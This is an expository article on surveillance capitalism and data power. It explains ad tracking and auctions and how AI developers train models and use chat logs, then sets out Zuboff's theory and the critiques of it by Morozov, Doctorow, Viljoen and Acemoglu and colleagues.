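# Surveillance capitalism, data power and the influence of AI developers on society

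## Background: how data and AI firms work

Surveillance capitalism is a name for an economic order that uses human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behaviour. Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor, popularised the term in the 2010s, writing mainly about Google and Facebook. Her critique is the best known of several about data power, the ability to govern, profit from or influence people by controlling data and the means of processing it.

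Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, critics have extended the argument to AI developers, the firms that train large general-purpose AI models. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, are also AI developers, so the original critique applies to them directly. OpenAI and Anthropic did not start out as advertising companies, and how well the critique fits them is disputed. Researchers in AI safety, a field with different roots, have meanwhile begun to worry about concentrated power for their own reasons. Judging between these accounts requires some knowledge of how an advertising business works and how a developer builds and sells a language model.

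### How advertising pays for a free service

An online service keeps a log of the requests it receives. Whenever someone searches, opens a page or plays a video, their device sends a request to the company's servers, which can record the account, the time, the rough location and what the person asked for. The company needs some of this information to fulfil the request.

The logging also reaches other companies' sites. A shop that wants to advertise or measure its visits puts a small piece of code, called a "pixel", on its pages, and the code reports visitors' actions to the advertising company that supplied it. Bonfils (2025), in *An Empirical Inquiry into Surveillance Capitalism*, estimated the reach of such trackers from the browsing data of people who used the Ghostery browser extension and agreed to share their data. Averaged over 2017 to 2025, Google's trackers were present on 98 percent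 of sites and in 78 percent of page loads. Facebook's figures were 54 and 21 percent. These figures probably overstate surveillance for advertising, because some trackers also deliver embedded video or handle log-ins.

The company uses the logs to build a profile. The fullest official account of this step comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. In December 2020 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Amazon, to explain their data practices. *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services* (2024), the resulting FTC staff report, describes profiles that combine what users typed in, what they did on the service and elsewhere, what some companies bought from data brokers, and what software inferred from the rest. For example, a person who kept reading recipes might be placed in a "Food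 and Drink" category. The companies often could not list all the data points they held. Their answers cover 2019 and 2020, so details are dated. Practices also varied, and at least one of the nine matched advertisements to context instead of targeting individuals.

Advertisers can then choose whom to reach by age, place or interest, upload a list of their own customers, or ask for a "lookalike audience" of people who resemble those customers. Someone can therefore end up in an audience because of what strangers did. FTC staff give the example of an app for looking up prescription medicines. The app's owner installs a social media platform's pixel, which sends the platform information about the app's users and what they do in the app. The owner then pays to show those users advertisements when they are back on the platform.

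Each time an advertising slot comes up, the company holds an auction to decide which advertisement appears. Instagram, which belongs to Meta, explains its version in its help pages. The system scores every advertisement whose target audience includes the user and shows the one with the highest score. The score is based on the advertiser's bid, a rating of the advertisement's quality, and an "estimated action rate", which is a forecast of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as installing an app. The forecast may draw on the user's activity both on and off Meta's services.

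A simplified example shows why the forecast is worth money. If quality is ignored, an advertisement's score is the bid multiplied by the predicted action rate. One advertiser bids $10 for an installation, and the forecast gives this user a 1 percent chance of installing. Another bids $4, with a forecast of 5 percent. Showing the first advertisement is worth 10 cents on average and showing the second is worth 20 cents, so the lower bidder wins. Without information about the user, Meta would have to use average rates and would more often show the less valuable advertisement.

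Google ranks search advertisements in a similar way. Advertisers set the most they will pay for a click and often pay less. The ranking also depends on the ad's quality and the context of the search, including the words typed, the location, the time, the device and other "user signals". The typed words can provide much of the information an advertiser needs. For example, an advertiser hardly needs a profile to find someone who searches for an emergency plumber. People tell a chatbot much more about what they want, which is partly why advertising in ChatGPT is of interest.

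Meta states that it does not sell users' information to advertisers or anyone else, which is a fair description of the ad auction. The advertiser pays to show an advertisement to a certain kind of person and gets no list of names. However, FTC staff found that most of the nine companies shared consumer information with third parties in other ways, and that several could not or would not identify every recipient.

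Bonfils calculates from company filings that advertising brought in nearly 97 percent of Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an average of 3.64 billion people using its services each day in September. Alphabet, Google's parent, got about 73 percent of its revenue from advertising last year, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. Google estimated in court that its exchange for advertising space on other companies' websites handles 55 million requests a second, according to Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*.

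### Making and running a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Nobody has to label the text, which people wrote for other purposes, as articles, books, program code or forum posts. Some of it contains personal information. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for *User Privacy and Large Language Models*.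 Five of the six companies acknowledge that they train on public web data, and OpenAI and Meta add that it may include personal information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also license text from others.

AI developers that have other products can also use data from those products. Meta trains on posts, photos and captions from its services, but not on private messages. Microsoft uses data from its search engine and from people's interactions with its advertisements. New public text is getting scarce because developers have already scraped most of the English-language web and more sites now block their crawlers. King and colleagues see this scarcity as an incentive for developers to collect more data from users.

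A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse to help with crimes, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the language model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. The ratings come from raters, many of them paid, and sometimes from ordinary users who click a thumbs-up. This method resembles the advertising auction, in which software also predicts a human reaction and the system is designed to elicit it. But the rating model predicts what raters in general approve of, while the action rate in an auction is a prediction about one particular person.

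Developers also train models on tasks that software can grade. The model repeatedly attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that has to pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. People supply the problems, answers and tests, which contain hardly any information about their private lives. To the extent that models improve in this way, their progress does not depend on collecting more personal information, which bears on whether AI developers need surveillance in the way advertising companies do.

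Finally the developer deploys the model on servers it runs or rents. People use it through a chat application, and other companies' software uses it through an API, a connection that sends text to the model and returns its answer. Either way the conversation passes through those servers, and the developer can store it. The developer can then train the model on the conversation, which slightly changes the parameters that every user shares. It can also keep notes on the individual user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. These notes don't change the parameters, and they resemble an advertiser's profile much more than the training changes do. King and colleagues report that OpenAI and Microsoft turned this kind of memory on by default. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which announces the company's newest model, advertises an "Active Memory" that keeps track of what matters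 to the user.

All six developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic was the last to do so. It had asked users for permission until it announced in August 2025 that they would have to opt out instead. Developers typically don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. Google keeps chats for 18 months unless the user chooses otherwise, and Anthropic keeps them for five years, or thirty days for people who have opted out of training. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely.

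What people type to a chatbot can reveal more than an entry in a form. King and colleagues contrast a record that someone has HIV with a conversation that also discloses how they contracted it. Their evidence comes from documents, mostly as of May 2025, in which companies reserve the right to do things with user data, often using the word "may". For Amazon, they had to rely on a notice in the chatbot itself. This evidence does not establish how much chat data any developer has actually trained on.

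### Who the developers are

Google and Meta are advertising conglomerates that also develop AI. They can fund models with advertising income and offer them to billions of existing users. Google has been among the leading developers for years. Meta's claim to be one of them is recent. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reported the launch of its models in October. Microsoft and Amazon are similar in size and breadth, but their main businesses are software, retail and cloud computing (renting out processing capacity).

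OpenAI and Anthropic are specialised developers whose main product is AI models. They sell subscriptions to individuals and model access to businesses. They began without a search engine or a social network, so they lacked the decades of behavioural records that such services collect. Even so, OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than half of the US chatbot market, according to 2025 estimates cited by King and colleagues.

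Another group publishes open weights, which are a model's trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Prominent examples are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France. When someone runs such a model on their own computers, the developer cannot see the conversations, withdraw the model or enforce its rules. The grouping is loose because Alibaba is also a shopping and cloud conglomerate, Meta released the weights of its earlier Llama models, and publishers of open weights often run their own chat services, where they can log conversations.

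### Four senses of power

Writers on all sides say these firms have power, but they mean different things by it. Market power is the ability to charge more, or offer something worse, without losing customers to a rival. A free service may make its offer worse by collecting more data about its users. FTC staff describe a loop in which user data helps a firm dominate its market, and dominance lets it collect more data. In April 2025, a US judge found that Google held an illegal monopoly over some advertising technology, but The Indian Express reported that she later declined to break up the business.

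The power to shape belief and behaviour is different from market power. A cement monopolist has a lot of market power but no special influence over people's opinions. A company can shape what people believe and do through the order of search results, the choice of an advertisement or the slant of a chatbot's answer, even when it has strong competitors.

Firms also set rules that others must follow. Meta decides what its users may post, Google sets terms on which publishers sell advertising space, and an AI developer decides which requests its model will refuse. Firms can do this without persuading anyone, and the people subject to the rules rarely have a vote on them. Coercive power, the ability to compel by force or the threat of it, still belongs almost entirely to states, though developers can supply or withhold the tools they use. Much of the debate is about whether a firm can turn a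 lead in the market into power over the rules or, in the extreme case, control of force.

### Where the positions part

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, especially systems that match or exceed human abilities. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Other researchers in the field test models for dangerous abilities or look for ways to keep people able to correct a system and shut it down. For a long time, safety researchers worried most about AI that nobody controls. But solving alignment does not settle whose aims a system serves. If AI systems can also replace the officials, soldiers and engineers whose cooperation every ruler now needs, whoever commands the systems can act without many people who might have refused to help. Several AI developers employ safety researchers,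 and all six developers in the study by King and colleagues belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for sharing safety practices.

The accounts differ about the source of power. Zuboff attributes it to behavioural data and the predictions that firms make from it. Other critics attribute it to the ties that data creates between people, to a colonial pattern of taking, or to chips, data centres and the money to build them. Many AI safety researchers attribute it to the capabilities of the systems themselves. The accounts disagree just as much about how power affects people, whether by steering them without their noticing, by setting the terms on which they live and work, or by making their cooperation unnecessary. Critics of the data economy describe a harm they believe is well under way, while the AI safety literature is mostly concerned with future harm.

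An answer to one of these questions tends to imply answers to others. If firms' power comes from personal data, a developer that trains largely on automatically graded tasks and earns its money from subscriptions should be less of a worry than Meta. If it comes from AI capability, that developer could easily be the greater worry.

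## Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism

In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Zuboff studied offices and factories that were installing computers. The computers did some of the work and kept a record of it, which led to new conflicts over who could see the record and who decided that. In her later theory, she asks the same questions about a record that covers most of daily life. She developed the theory in newspaper articles from 2013, an academic article in 2015 and a 660-page book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Her article *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019) sets out the core of the argument in a few pages.

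### From search logs to prediction products

Zuboff traces surveillance capitalism to Google around 2000. The company had stored its search logs carelessly and treated them as waste until its engineers realised that the logs could improve the search engine. If most people who typed a phrase skipped the first result and clicked on the third, the third probably belonged at the top. Zuboff calls this the "behavioural value reinvestment cycle", because all the value in the data went back to users as better results. She regards this stage as benign, but it left Google with nothing to sell.

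After the dotcom crash, investors wanted revenue. Advertisers at the time chose which search terms their advertisements would appear beside. Google started using its logs to match advertisements to searches by estimating each advertisement's click-through rate, the share of people shown it who click. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data about users beyond what is needed to provide or improve the service. The same log entry can both improve a search result and help predict a click, so whether it counts as surplus depends on how it is used.

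Software turns the surplus into prediction products, forecasts of what someone will do, which firms sell in what Zuboff calls "behavioural futures markets". She argues that these markets trade in future human actions, much as an ordinary futures exchange trades in wheat for later delivery. The comparison is loose because, as in Meta's auction, the advertiser buys clicks or showings and never receives the forecast. When advertisers pay by the click, Google bears the cost of a wrong forecast, because a showing that nobody clicks on earns nothing.

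Zuboff argues that users of a free service supply the raw material for forecasts of their behaviour, which are sold to businesses. She therefore rejects the common saying that the users are the product. She thinks this arrangement changes what people can do about surveillance capitalism. Workers and customers were able to restrain industrial capitalism partly because firms needed them, and surveillance firms need fewer of both. In an interview with the journalist John Naughton, *'The goal is to automate us'* (2019), she points out that General Motors employed more people at the height of the Great Depression than Google or Facebook did at the height of their market value.

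Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, and Zuboff attributes the growth to behavioral surplus. The figures alone can't establish this, because many more people were searching the web by 2004 and advertisers could already learn a good deal from their search terms. But the forecasts clearly had value, and simple arithmetic shows why a firm that has them keeps wanting better ones.

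### Why the firm always wants more data

Suppose an advertiser bids $5 a click and, for simplicity, pays the full bid. If Google shows the advertisement to people who click 0.2 percent of the time, a thousand showings produce two clicks and $10. With better data, Google can pick out people who click 0.6 percent of the time, and a thousand showings produce six clicks and $30.

The firm earns the extra $20 without using more advertising space or charging more per click. Over a billion showings, that adds up to $20 million, so the firm could justify spending almost that much on the data and software that made the difference. Raising the click rate by another 0.4 percentage points would earn another $20 per thousand showings, so the reward for each further improvement doesn't shrink as the forecasts get better, although improvements presumably become harder to find. If a rival has the better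 forecasts, it earns $30 where this firm earns $10, and can use the difference to outbid this firm for advertising space on other companies' sites.

Zuboff calls the resulting pressure the "extraction imperative". Firms learn that more data gives better forecasts, so they collect more of it. They then learn that varied data improves forecasts further, so they expand from desktop computers to phones, cars and living rooms. Her example is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. By 2018 Amazon had agreements to install its speakers in nearly 5,000 Las Vegas hotel rooms and in the ceilings of new houses. It had also filed patents on software that would listen for words such as "bought" and "love" and respond with offers.

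Nobody in the $5 example changed their behaviour. Google only changed who saw the advertisement.

### From predicting behaviour to shaping it

Sorting people has a limit, since even in the better audience 994 out of 1,000 showings produce no click. A firm that can also alter the situation, by timing a notification, offering a reward or showing what a user's friends have done, may be able to raise the click rate. If the rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9 percent, the thousand showings bring in $45. Zuboff argues that the surest way to predict behaviour is to intervene and shape it. But certainty alone earns little, since Google can already be almost sure that a given person won't click. Shaping behaviour is profitable when it makes an outcome that someone pays for more likely.

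Zuboff gives Naughton two examples. In its "contagion" experiments, Facebook altered what users saw and measured the effects on their voting and mood. Pokémon Go, a phone game developed within Google, sent players walking to real places.

Zuboff calls this capacity instrumentarian power, which works by knowing and steering behaviour, without violence or belief. She contrasts it with the power of a totalitarian state, which demands that its subjects believe its one truth and terrorises those who don't. An instrumentarian firm doesn't care what people believe, as long as enough of them behave in ways that make it money. Zuboff (2022) adds in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* that this power can be owned or rented, so a political campaign can pay to use it temporarily. She calls the network of devices and software through which it works "Big Other", to distinguish it from Orwell's Big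 Brother.

Someone steered by the order of posts in a news feed may mistake the result for their own choice and, unlike someone who fears the secret police, may not know there is anything to resist. This also makes the theory hard to test, because people can't report steering they don't notice. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that compare people who were steered with people who weren't.

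### Four stages

The 2022 paper reorganizes the theory as a history in four stages, each making the next possible. In each stage, a new way of making money gives firms control over something that people or governments used to decide, and also harms society.

| Stage | Economic operation | Governance gain | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodification of behaviour | Secret collection of data on a massive scale | Deciding who may know about a person's life | Loss of privacy; corrupt information spreads |
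| Concentration of computational knowledge | Turning data into knowledge with AI that few firms control | Deciding what becomes knowledge and who receives it | Epistemic inequality |
| Remote actuation of behaviour | Targeting and ranking that change what people do | Steering individual and collective behaviour | Public debate arranged for profit |
| Systemic dominance | Using control of essential digital infrastructure as leverage | Setting terms for governments themselves | Trust moves from democratic institutions to private systems |

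Zuboff argues that the first stage needed political help. The first principle of the Clinton administration's 1997 plan for electronic commerce was that the private sector should lead. Three years later, a majority of the FTC's commissioners concluded that self-regulation was not enough and proposed basic federal privacy rules. After September 11, 2001, Congress lost interest in such rules, and the security agencies wanted the data the companies were collecting. In her view, technology did not make this outcome inevitable, so governments can still reverse it.

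Zuboff says that in this stage people lost a right to decide whether others know something about them. She argues that privacy has been redistributed more than destroyed, since the companies keep plenty of it for themselves.

Zuboff thinks false information spreads on Facebook because the company is indifferent to the meaning of what its users say. In her view, Facebook applied to human conversation the approach Claude Shannon took when he founded information theory in 1948, which treated the meaning of a message as irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting it. A false post that gets people to comment produces as much usable data as a true one, and often gets more comments. Her best evidence is a leaked 2021 document by Facebook's privacy engineers. They wrote that the company's advertising models used 15,000 features, and that one of these, which recorded whether a user's home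 city had changed, drew on about 6,000 tables of data. They could not confidently promise that a particular kind of data would stay out of a particular use. This fits the FTC staff's finding that companies often could not list the data points they held.

### What the second stage says about AI

Zuboff starts her account of AI with the claim that data on this scale is worth little without machine learning to analyse it, and that machine learning cannot perform without an ever-growing supply of human data. The firms with the most data therefore learn fastest, which brings them more customers and more data. She takes this loop from a 2021 study of the AI market by Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, who call the effect "economies of learning".

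The concentration she describes extends beyond data. The same few firms build the largest data centres and undersea cables, lead in advanced chips, buy promising start-ups and hire the specialists. More than 211 AI professors took full-time or part-time jobs in industry between 2004 and 2018. By 2016, 57 percent of new American computer science PhDs went into industry and 11 percent into tenure-track posts. As a result, the firms influence which questions researchers ask. A university might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might study whether people who post sad things stay online longer. The firms also tend to keep their findings secret.

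Epistemic inequality, the harm in this stage, is the gap between what firms can know about people and what people can know about themselves and the firms. Zuboff treats it as a form of social inequality in its own right. It also affects governments. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission on AI and national security that Congress set up in 2018, and 11 of the 13 members other than the chair and vice-chair were technology executives. In its interim report, the commission wrote that government depended on the commercial sector, but that industry did not depend on government business.

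In her conclusion, Zuboff says that the tech giants' dominance of AI "wholly depends" on their advantage in secretly extracting human data. Her own evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. Chips, data centres and scarce specialists are advantages too, and a ban on secret data collection wouldn't remove them. She could reply that surveillance profits paid for them. That is a good answer for Google and Meta, which get most of their revenue from advertising, but a weaker one for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raised their early money from investors.

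The paper was published on November 21, 2022, nine days before ChatGPT's release. The AI it describes mostly predicts what people will do or which illnesses they will get. Such systems need records of individuals, whereas a language model needs text that people wrote. The phrase "human-generated data" covers both, which makes the step from one to the other look smaller than it is.

Zuboff told Naughton in 2019 that Google made two unilateral claims, first to the World Wide Web as material for its search engine, and then to people's private experience as material for predictions. She dates surveillance capitalism from the second claim. A developer that trains a model on public web pages repeats the first. Chat logs are harder to classify because their status depends on how the developer uses them. If it trains on them only to improve its chatbot, it is reinvesting the data in the service,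 which Zuboff's theory treats as benign. If it uses them to target advertisements, they are clearly surplus. Her definition does not settle the intermediate case in which a developer uses a customer's chats to improve a model that it sells to the customer's employer as a replacement for staff.

In an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País in December 2025, Zuboff presented AI as a continuation of surveillance capitalism with new methods. This fits Google and Meta, whose advertising systems used machine learning to predict behaviour long before the companies sold chatbots. Her view also implies that the specialised AI developers make their money in this way, which the four stages don't establish.

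Zuboff's announced book on AI has not appeared. Profile Books, her British publisher, lists an untitled book by her for March 18, 2027. The bookseller Blackwell's had listed it for September 2026. This may be the AI book, but the publisher's description is about surveillance capitalism and democracy and doesn't mention AI.

### Steering voters and overruling governments

Zuboff's main example of the third stage is Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2020 the British broadcaster Channel 4 News obtained a campaign database covering almost 200 million Americans. The campaign had marked some of them, including 3.5 million Black citizens, for "deterrence", meaning it hoped they would stay at home on election day. In Wisconsin, Black voters made up 5.4 percent of the population and 17 percent of the deterrence group. Facebook staff worked inside the campaign, whose advertisements reached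 only the people it had chosen.

The attempt is well documented, but its effect is much less certain. Zuboff says the targeting "tipped the scales" for Trump and cites the fall in Black turnout from 66.6 percent in 2012 to 59.6 percent in 2016. She also cites a Washington Post analysis that found a drop of 5.3 points in swing states, where the campaign was said to have concentrated its targeting, and 4.3 points elsewhere. Even if the campaign caused that whole one-point difference, turnout in swing states would still have fallen by more than four points without it. Barack Obama's absence from the ballot in 2016 may explain some of that fall.

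Her evidence about Facebook's 2018 news feed is stronger. The company began to rank posts by how many comments, shares and emotional reactions they attracted. Political parties in Poland and elsewhere in Europe complained that this rewarded provocation, and said they were publishing far more negative material as a result. The change in software did change the parties' behaviour, but they knew what was happening and adapted on purpose. They were responding to a rule that Facebook had set, which is a different kind of power from steering people without their knowledge.

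The fourth stage concerns a dispute during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 a European consortium was designing phone software that would warn people who had been near an infected person and give health authorities data about the spread of the disease. Some researchers had left the consortium because they feared what governments might do with such data, and they proposed keeping almost all of it on the phone. Apple and Google, whose operating systems run most of the world's smartphones, adopted a version of this proposal, and Apple refused to make the changes that the consortium's design needed. Ministers from Germany, France, Italy and Spain agreed to press Apple together, but it still refused. Germany gave way and most of the EU followed. France built its own app, which never got as many users as France had hoped.

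Zuboff concludes that two companies overruled elected governments on a matter of public health. This is hard to dispute, although some 300 scientists had publicly argued for strict privacy limits like those in the companies' design. Her explanation is less convincing. Apple won because it controlled the operating system, not because it held behavioural surplus, and the design it insisted on kept data away from governments. Zuboff replies that people trusted Apple over their own health ministries partly because twenty years of unchecked surveillance had taught them to distrust everyone, and that whoever controls an operating system can later change what it collects. Even so, in her clearest case of a firm defeating a state, the firm's power came from its control of infrastructure.

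### Abolition instead of regulation

Zuboff thinks the later harms all grow out of the first stage, so she proposes that democracies outlaw the secret, massive-scale extraction of data about people. She compares this to child labour, which societies abolished rather than regulating how many hours a five-year-old could work in a factory. In her view, rules about which posts a platform must remove come too late and draw governments into deciding what people may say. A ban on extraction would avoid that because it applies whatever the content. She welcomes the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act of 2022, which impose duties on large platforms, as steps towards abolition.

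The leaked Facebook document is important to this argument because if the company cannot trace its own data, it cannot obey a rule about how to use it, and regulation is only for show. However, the engineers said that building systems to track the data would take several years and a lot of investment, not that compliance was impossible. A regulator could read that as a reason to set a distant deadline and enforce it.

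The word "secret" also makes it unclear whether the ban applies when a company explains what it collects and users click to agree. Zuboff would presumably say that clicking to accept terms nobody reads is not a real decision, but a statute would have to define what counts as one. It would also have to distinguish surplus from data that improves the service, even though the same log entry can be both.

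### Does surveillance explain too much?

In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a long review of the 2019 book, Evgeny Morozov (2019), a writer on technology and politics, agrees that companies funded by advertising have reasons to collect ever more data and that this harms users and democracy. He objects that Zuboff emphasises surveillance and gives too little attention to capitalism. In his view, she explains the part of a firm's value that comes from behavioural surplus but not how the digital economy produces the rest. Google's profits might come partly from its forecasts, but also from a search engine that rivals can't match and from millions of people who write web pages without pay. Morozov argues that we can't judge whether surveillance capitalism is worse than other kinds of digital capitalism without an account of all these sources of profit. He adds that a choice between Google's business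 model and Apple's leaves out the choice about capitalism itself.

Zuboff has a fair answer to part of this criticism. She says that the older "laws of motion" of capitalism, such as competition and the pursuit of profit, still operate, and that she is studying what they lead to once firms can make money from predicting behaviour. The $5 example supports this. Any business wants profit, but only a business paid for predictions has a reason to want data from your car and your kitchen to sell you shoes. By 2022 she had also put Apple among the giants, so the contrast with Google no longer matters much. But she still lacks a general account of value, which she would need to show that dominance in AI depends wholly on data extraction.

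Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights activist, makes a more direct attack in his short 2020 book *How to destroy surveillance capitalism?*. According to the standard critique, as he summarises it in Boing Boing (2020), machine learning lets the companies shape our behaviour so thoroughly that we can no longer reward good firms and punish bad ones, so the usual remedies for monopoly fail. He thinks this gives the companies far too much credit. He told CoinDesk (2020) that the people who run them are "completely normal sociopaths" whose offences are easy to understand. On his account, Facebook and Google are monopolies that profit by helping advertisers, and sometimes extremists, find people who are already interested. Governments know how to deal with monopolies and can break them up.

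Zuboff answers this kind of argument in the 2022 paper. She accepts that the firms have monopoly power in their markets, but says they share a way of making money that competition policy does not address. Her theory implies that competition can make surveillance worse, because firms collect data to compete on the quality of their predictions. Breaking Google into three companies might therefore produce three companies competing to collect data. Doctorow could best respond that people who could easily leave would choose a service that spied on them less. That depends on whether users notice the difference, care enough to move, and can take their friends with them. He devotes a section of the book to the last of these problems, Facebook's "monopoly over your friends".

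Zuboff and Doctorow disagree less about how the firms make money than their language suggests. In the $5 example, a firm can triple its revenue just by finding people who are already likely to click, without controlling anyone's mind. So if Doctorow is right about persuasion, Zuboff's explanation of why firms collect so much data still holds, but her claims about instrumentarian power might not.

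Doctorow also suspects that critics have believed the advertisers' own sales talk. In an interview on the podcast Big Tech, he discussed the powers of manipulation that technology firms advertise to their customers, which his book treats as largely an illusion. He said that someone who shows advertisements for cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders has found an audience but is not controlling minds. Parts of Zuboff's 2022 paper are open to this criticism. To show that the Trump campaign's targeting worked, she quotes its digital director boasting that "we own the future of the Republican Party", and a Facebook executive calling it the best digital campaign he had ever seen. Both had an interest in saying that it worked. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, notes that Obama's campaigns had pioneered the same kind of data-driven targeting, sometimes with the same data scientists, which makes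 it harder to present the targeting used in 2016 as a sudden new power.

Some of Zuboff's evidence comes from people who were not selling anything. Facebook's privacy engineers were warning their own managers, as were the employees who wrote in a 2018 internal presentation that the company's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". The contagion experiments measured actual effects. None of this shows that anyone can steer a particular voter at will, and experiments are needed to establish how well targeted persuasion works. But the business does not need large effects. At a click rate of 0.6 percent, almost everyone ignores the advertisement, yet it still earns three times as much as before. Even an advertiser who believes the sales claims and overpays for weak targeting gives the firm more money to spend on collecting data.

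## Data as a social relation and as a colonial resource

Firms predict what one person will do mostly from the records of other people. An advertising system, for example, predicts that someone will click because thousands of similar people already have. Several critics conclude from this that the wrong lies in the relations data creates between people, and that giving each person more control over their own data won't fix it. Zuboff's theory, by contrast, treats the person whose experience a firm records as the main victim of data collection.

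### Using Adam's data to act on Ben

Viljoen (2021), a law professor at the University of Michigan, works this argument out in detail in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*. She imagines a company that sells the police software for recognising gang tattoos. Adam, who regrets having belonged to a gang, posts a photograph of his tattoo on a site for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang sign, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the site and trains its software on the photographs. The police then use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

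Adam has no complaint, since he shared the picture willingly and approves of its use. Ben never dealt with the company. Viljoen calls Adam's tie to the company a vertical data relation. She calls his tie to Ben, or to anyone else the company can classify using what it learned from Adam, a horizontal one. She argues that privacy law deals almost entirely with vertical relations.

Horizontal relations are common, and the lookalike audiences that advertisers buy depend on them. In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen gives the example of a genetic test, which reveals something about the customer's relatives whether or not they agreed.

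Viljoen accepts that what happens to Ben is an externality, the economic term for a cost that a deal imposes on outsiders, but she thinks this description is incomplete. A factory owner would probably eliminate pollution if doing so were free, but a data firm that eliminated its horizontal relations would destroy its own business, because what it learns from Adam is valuable largely for predicting other people. In her view, this is why firms work so hard to collect data from everyone, even though any one person's record is worth almost nothing.

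### What consent and payment leave out

Viljoen divides most proposals for reform into two groups. Some would treat data as property that firms must pay for. Others, in which she includes Zuboff's, would treat data as an extension of the person and give people rights over it that they cannot sign away. Payment would give Adam some money but leave Ben in detention. It would also put the most pressure to sell on people in the greatest need of money. A right to refuse would let Adam withhold his photograph, but he doesn't want to, and the company could learn the same thing from someone else with that tattoo.

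Individual rights can protect Ben more than this example suggests. In another version, the police photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in custody, and Viljoen agrees that a right to refuse would then probably protect both men. European data law also gives firms duties that don't depend on anyone's consent. Her argument is strongest where people are content to supply their data and its use harms someone else.

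The harm can also fall very unevenly. In another of her examples, Alice installs a camera doorbell and shares its alerts with her neighbours and the local police. The camera affects her neighbours Beatrice and Cara in the same way, but Cara, who is Black, runs a greater risk of violence as a result than Beatrice, who is white. In a real case with the same structure, US immigration authorities bought location data that phone apps had gathered from millions of people, and used it to find suspected undocumented immigrants. Most of the phones' owners had nothing to fear from this.

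Viljoen concludes that collecting and using data is wrong when it creates or deepens unequal relations between people, such as exploitation or racial oppression. Consent from the person who supplied the data, or payment to them, doesn't determine whether it is wrong. Ari Waldman reviewed an early version of the paper for Jotwell, a journal in which law professors recommend new work, and concluded that anyone who uses services that collect data becomes an unwitting accomplice in what firms do to everyone else.

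Viljoen's remedy is democratic control. She imagines two organisations that record every use of water in the homes of a drought-prone town. Watercorp, a company, sells what it learns to insurers and employers and nudges households towards a client's bottled drinks. Waterorg, the public water authority, uses the same kind of records to plan fair rationing. A household that objects to Waterorg gains little by withdrawing, because the authority can estimate its habits from similar households. If many households withdraw, the plan gets worse for everyone, and worst for the poor districts where the risk of shortages is highest. Viljoen therefore thinks Waterorg may legitimately make collection compulsory, as long as the people affected have a real say in its purposes.

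She thinks theories like Zuboff's, on which it is objectionable to make people's inner lives legible at all, give no way to distinguish Waterorg from Watercorp. That is a little unfair to Zuboff, because her concept of behavioural surplus does distinguish them. The records Watercorp sells to insurers are clearly surplus, but Waterorg's are not, because planning the water supply is part of the service it provides.

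The immigration case shows a difficulty with democratic control, because the agencies that bought the location data belonged to an elected government, but the people they were looking for couldn't vote. Beyond majority rule, Viljoen wants institutions in which people stand as equals, with constitutional limits on what the state may do with the data. The immigration case would fail that standard, but she leaves open how to decide who belongs to the relevant public. A town can vote on its own water records, but it is much harder to say who should vote on a set of photographs that a company in one country uses to classify people in fifty others.

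### Why data gets cheaper when other people share

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, use a small economic model to show how sensible individual choices can add up to a bad result. In the model, a platform tries to estimate a trait of each user, such as a taste or a habit. The researchers use the term "data externality" for the effect of one person's disclosure on what the platform knows about others.

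Suppose a platform has two users, you and one other person, and is trying to estimate a trait of each. Its initial uncertainty about each trait, measured as a variance, is 1. The two traits have a correlation of 0.8, so you resemble each other closely. Behaviour is an imperfect guide to what someone is like, so the platform can only collect each person's trait plus random noise, also with a variance of 1.

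If only you share, half the variation in your data comes from your trait and half from noise, and the platform's uncertainty about you falls by 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If only the other person shares, it falls by 0.8²/(1 + 1) = 0.32, to 0.68, although you have disclosed nothing. If you then share as well, your data reduces it by a further 0.68²/(0.68 + 1), or about 0.275, for a total reduction of about 0.595.

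Suppose you value your privacy at *v* for each unit of uncertainty. The platform offers the lowest price you would accept, which is the value of the privacy you would lose by sharing. If nobody else shared, that would be 0.5*v*. Once the other person has shared, 0.32 is lost whatever you do, so you would accept about 0.275*v*, which is 45 percent less, even though you value your privacy as much as before. The other person's price falls for the same reason. In this model, then, people's readiness to hand over data for little or nothing doesn't show that they don't care much about privacy, although economists have often taken it as evidence of that.

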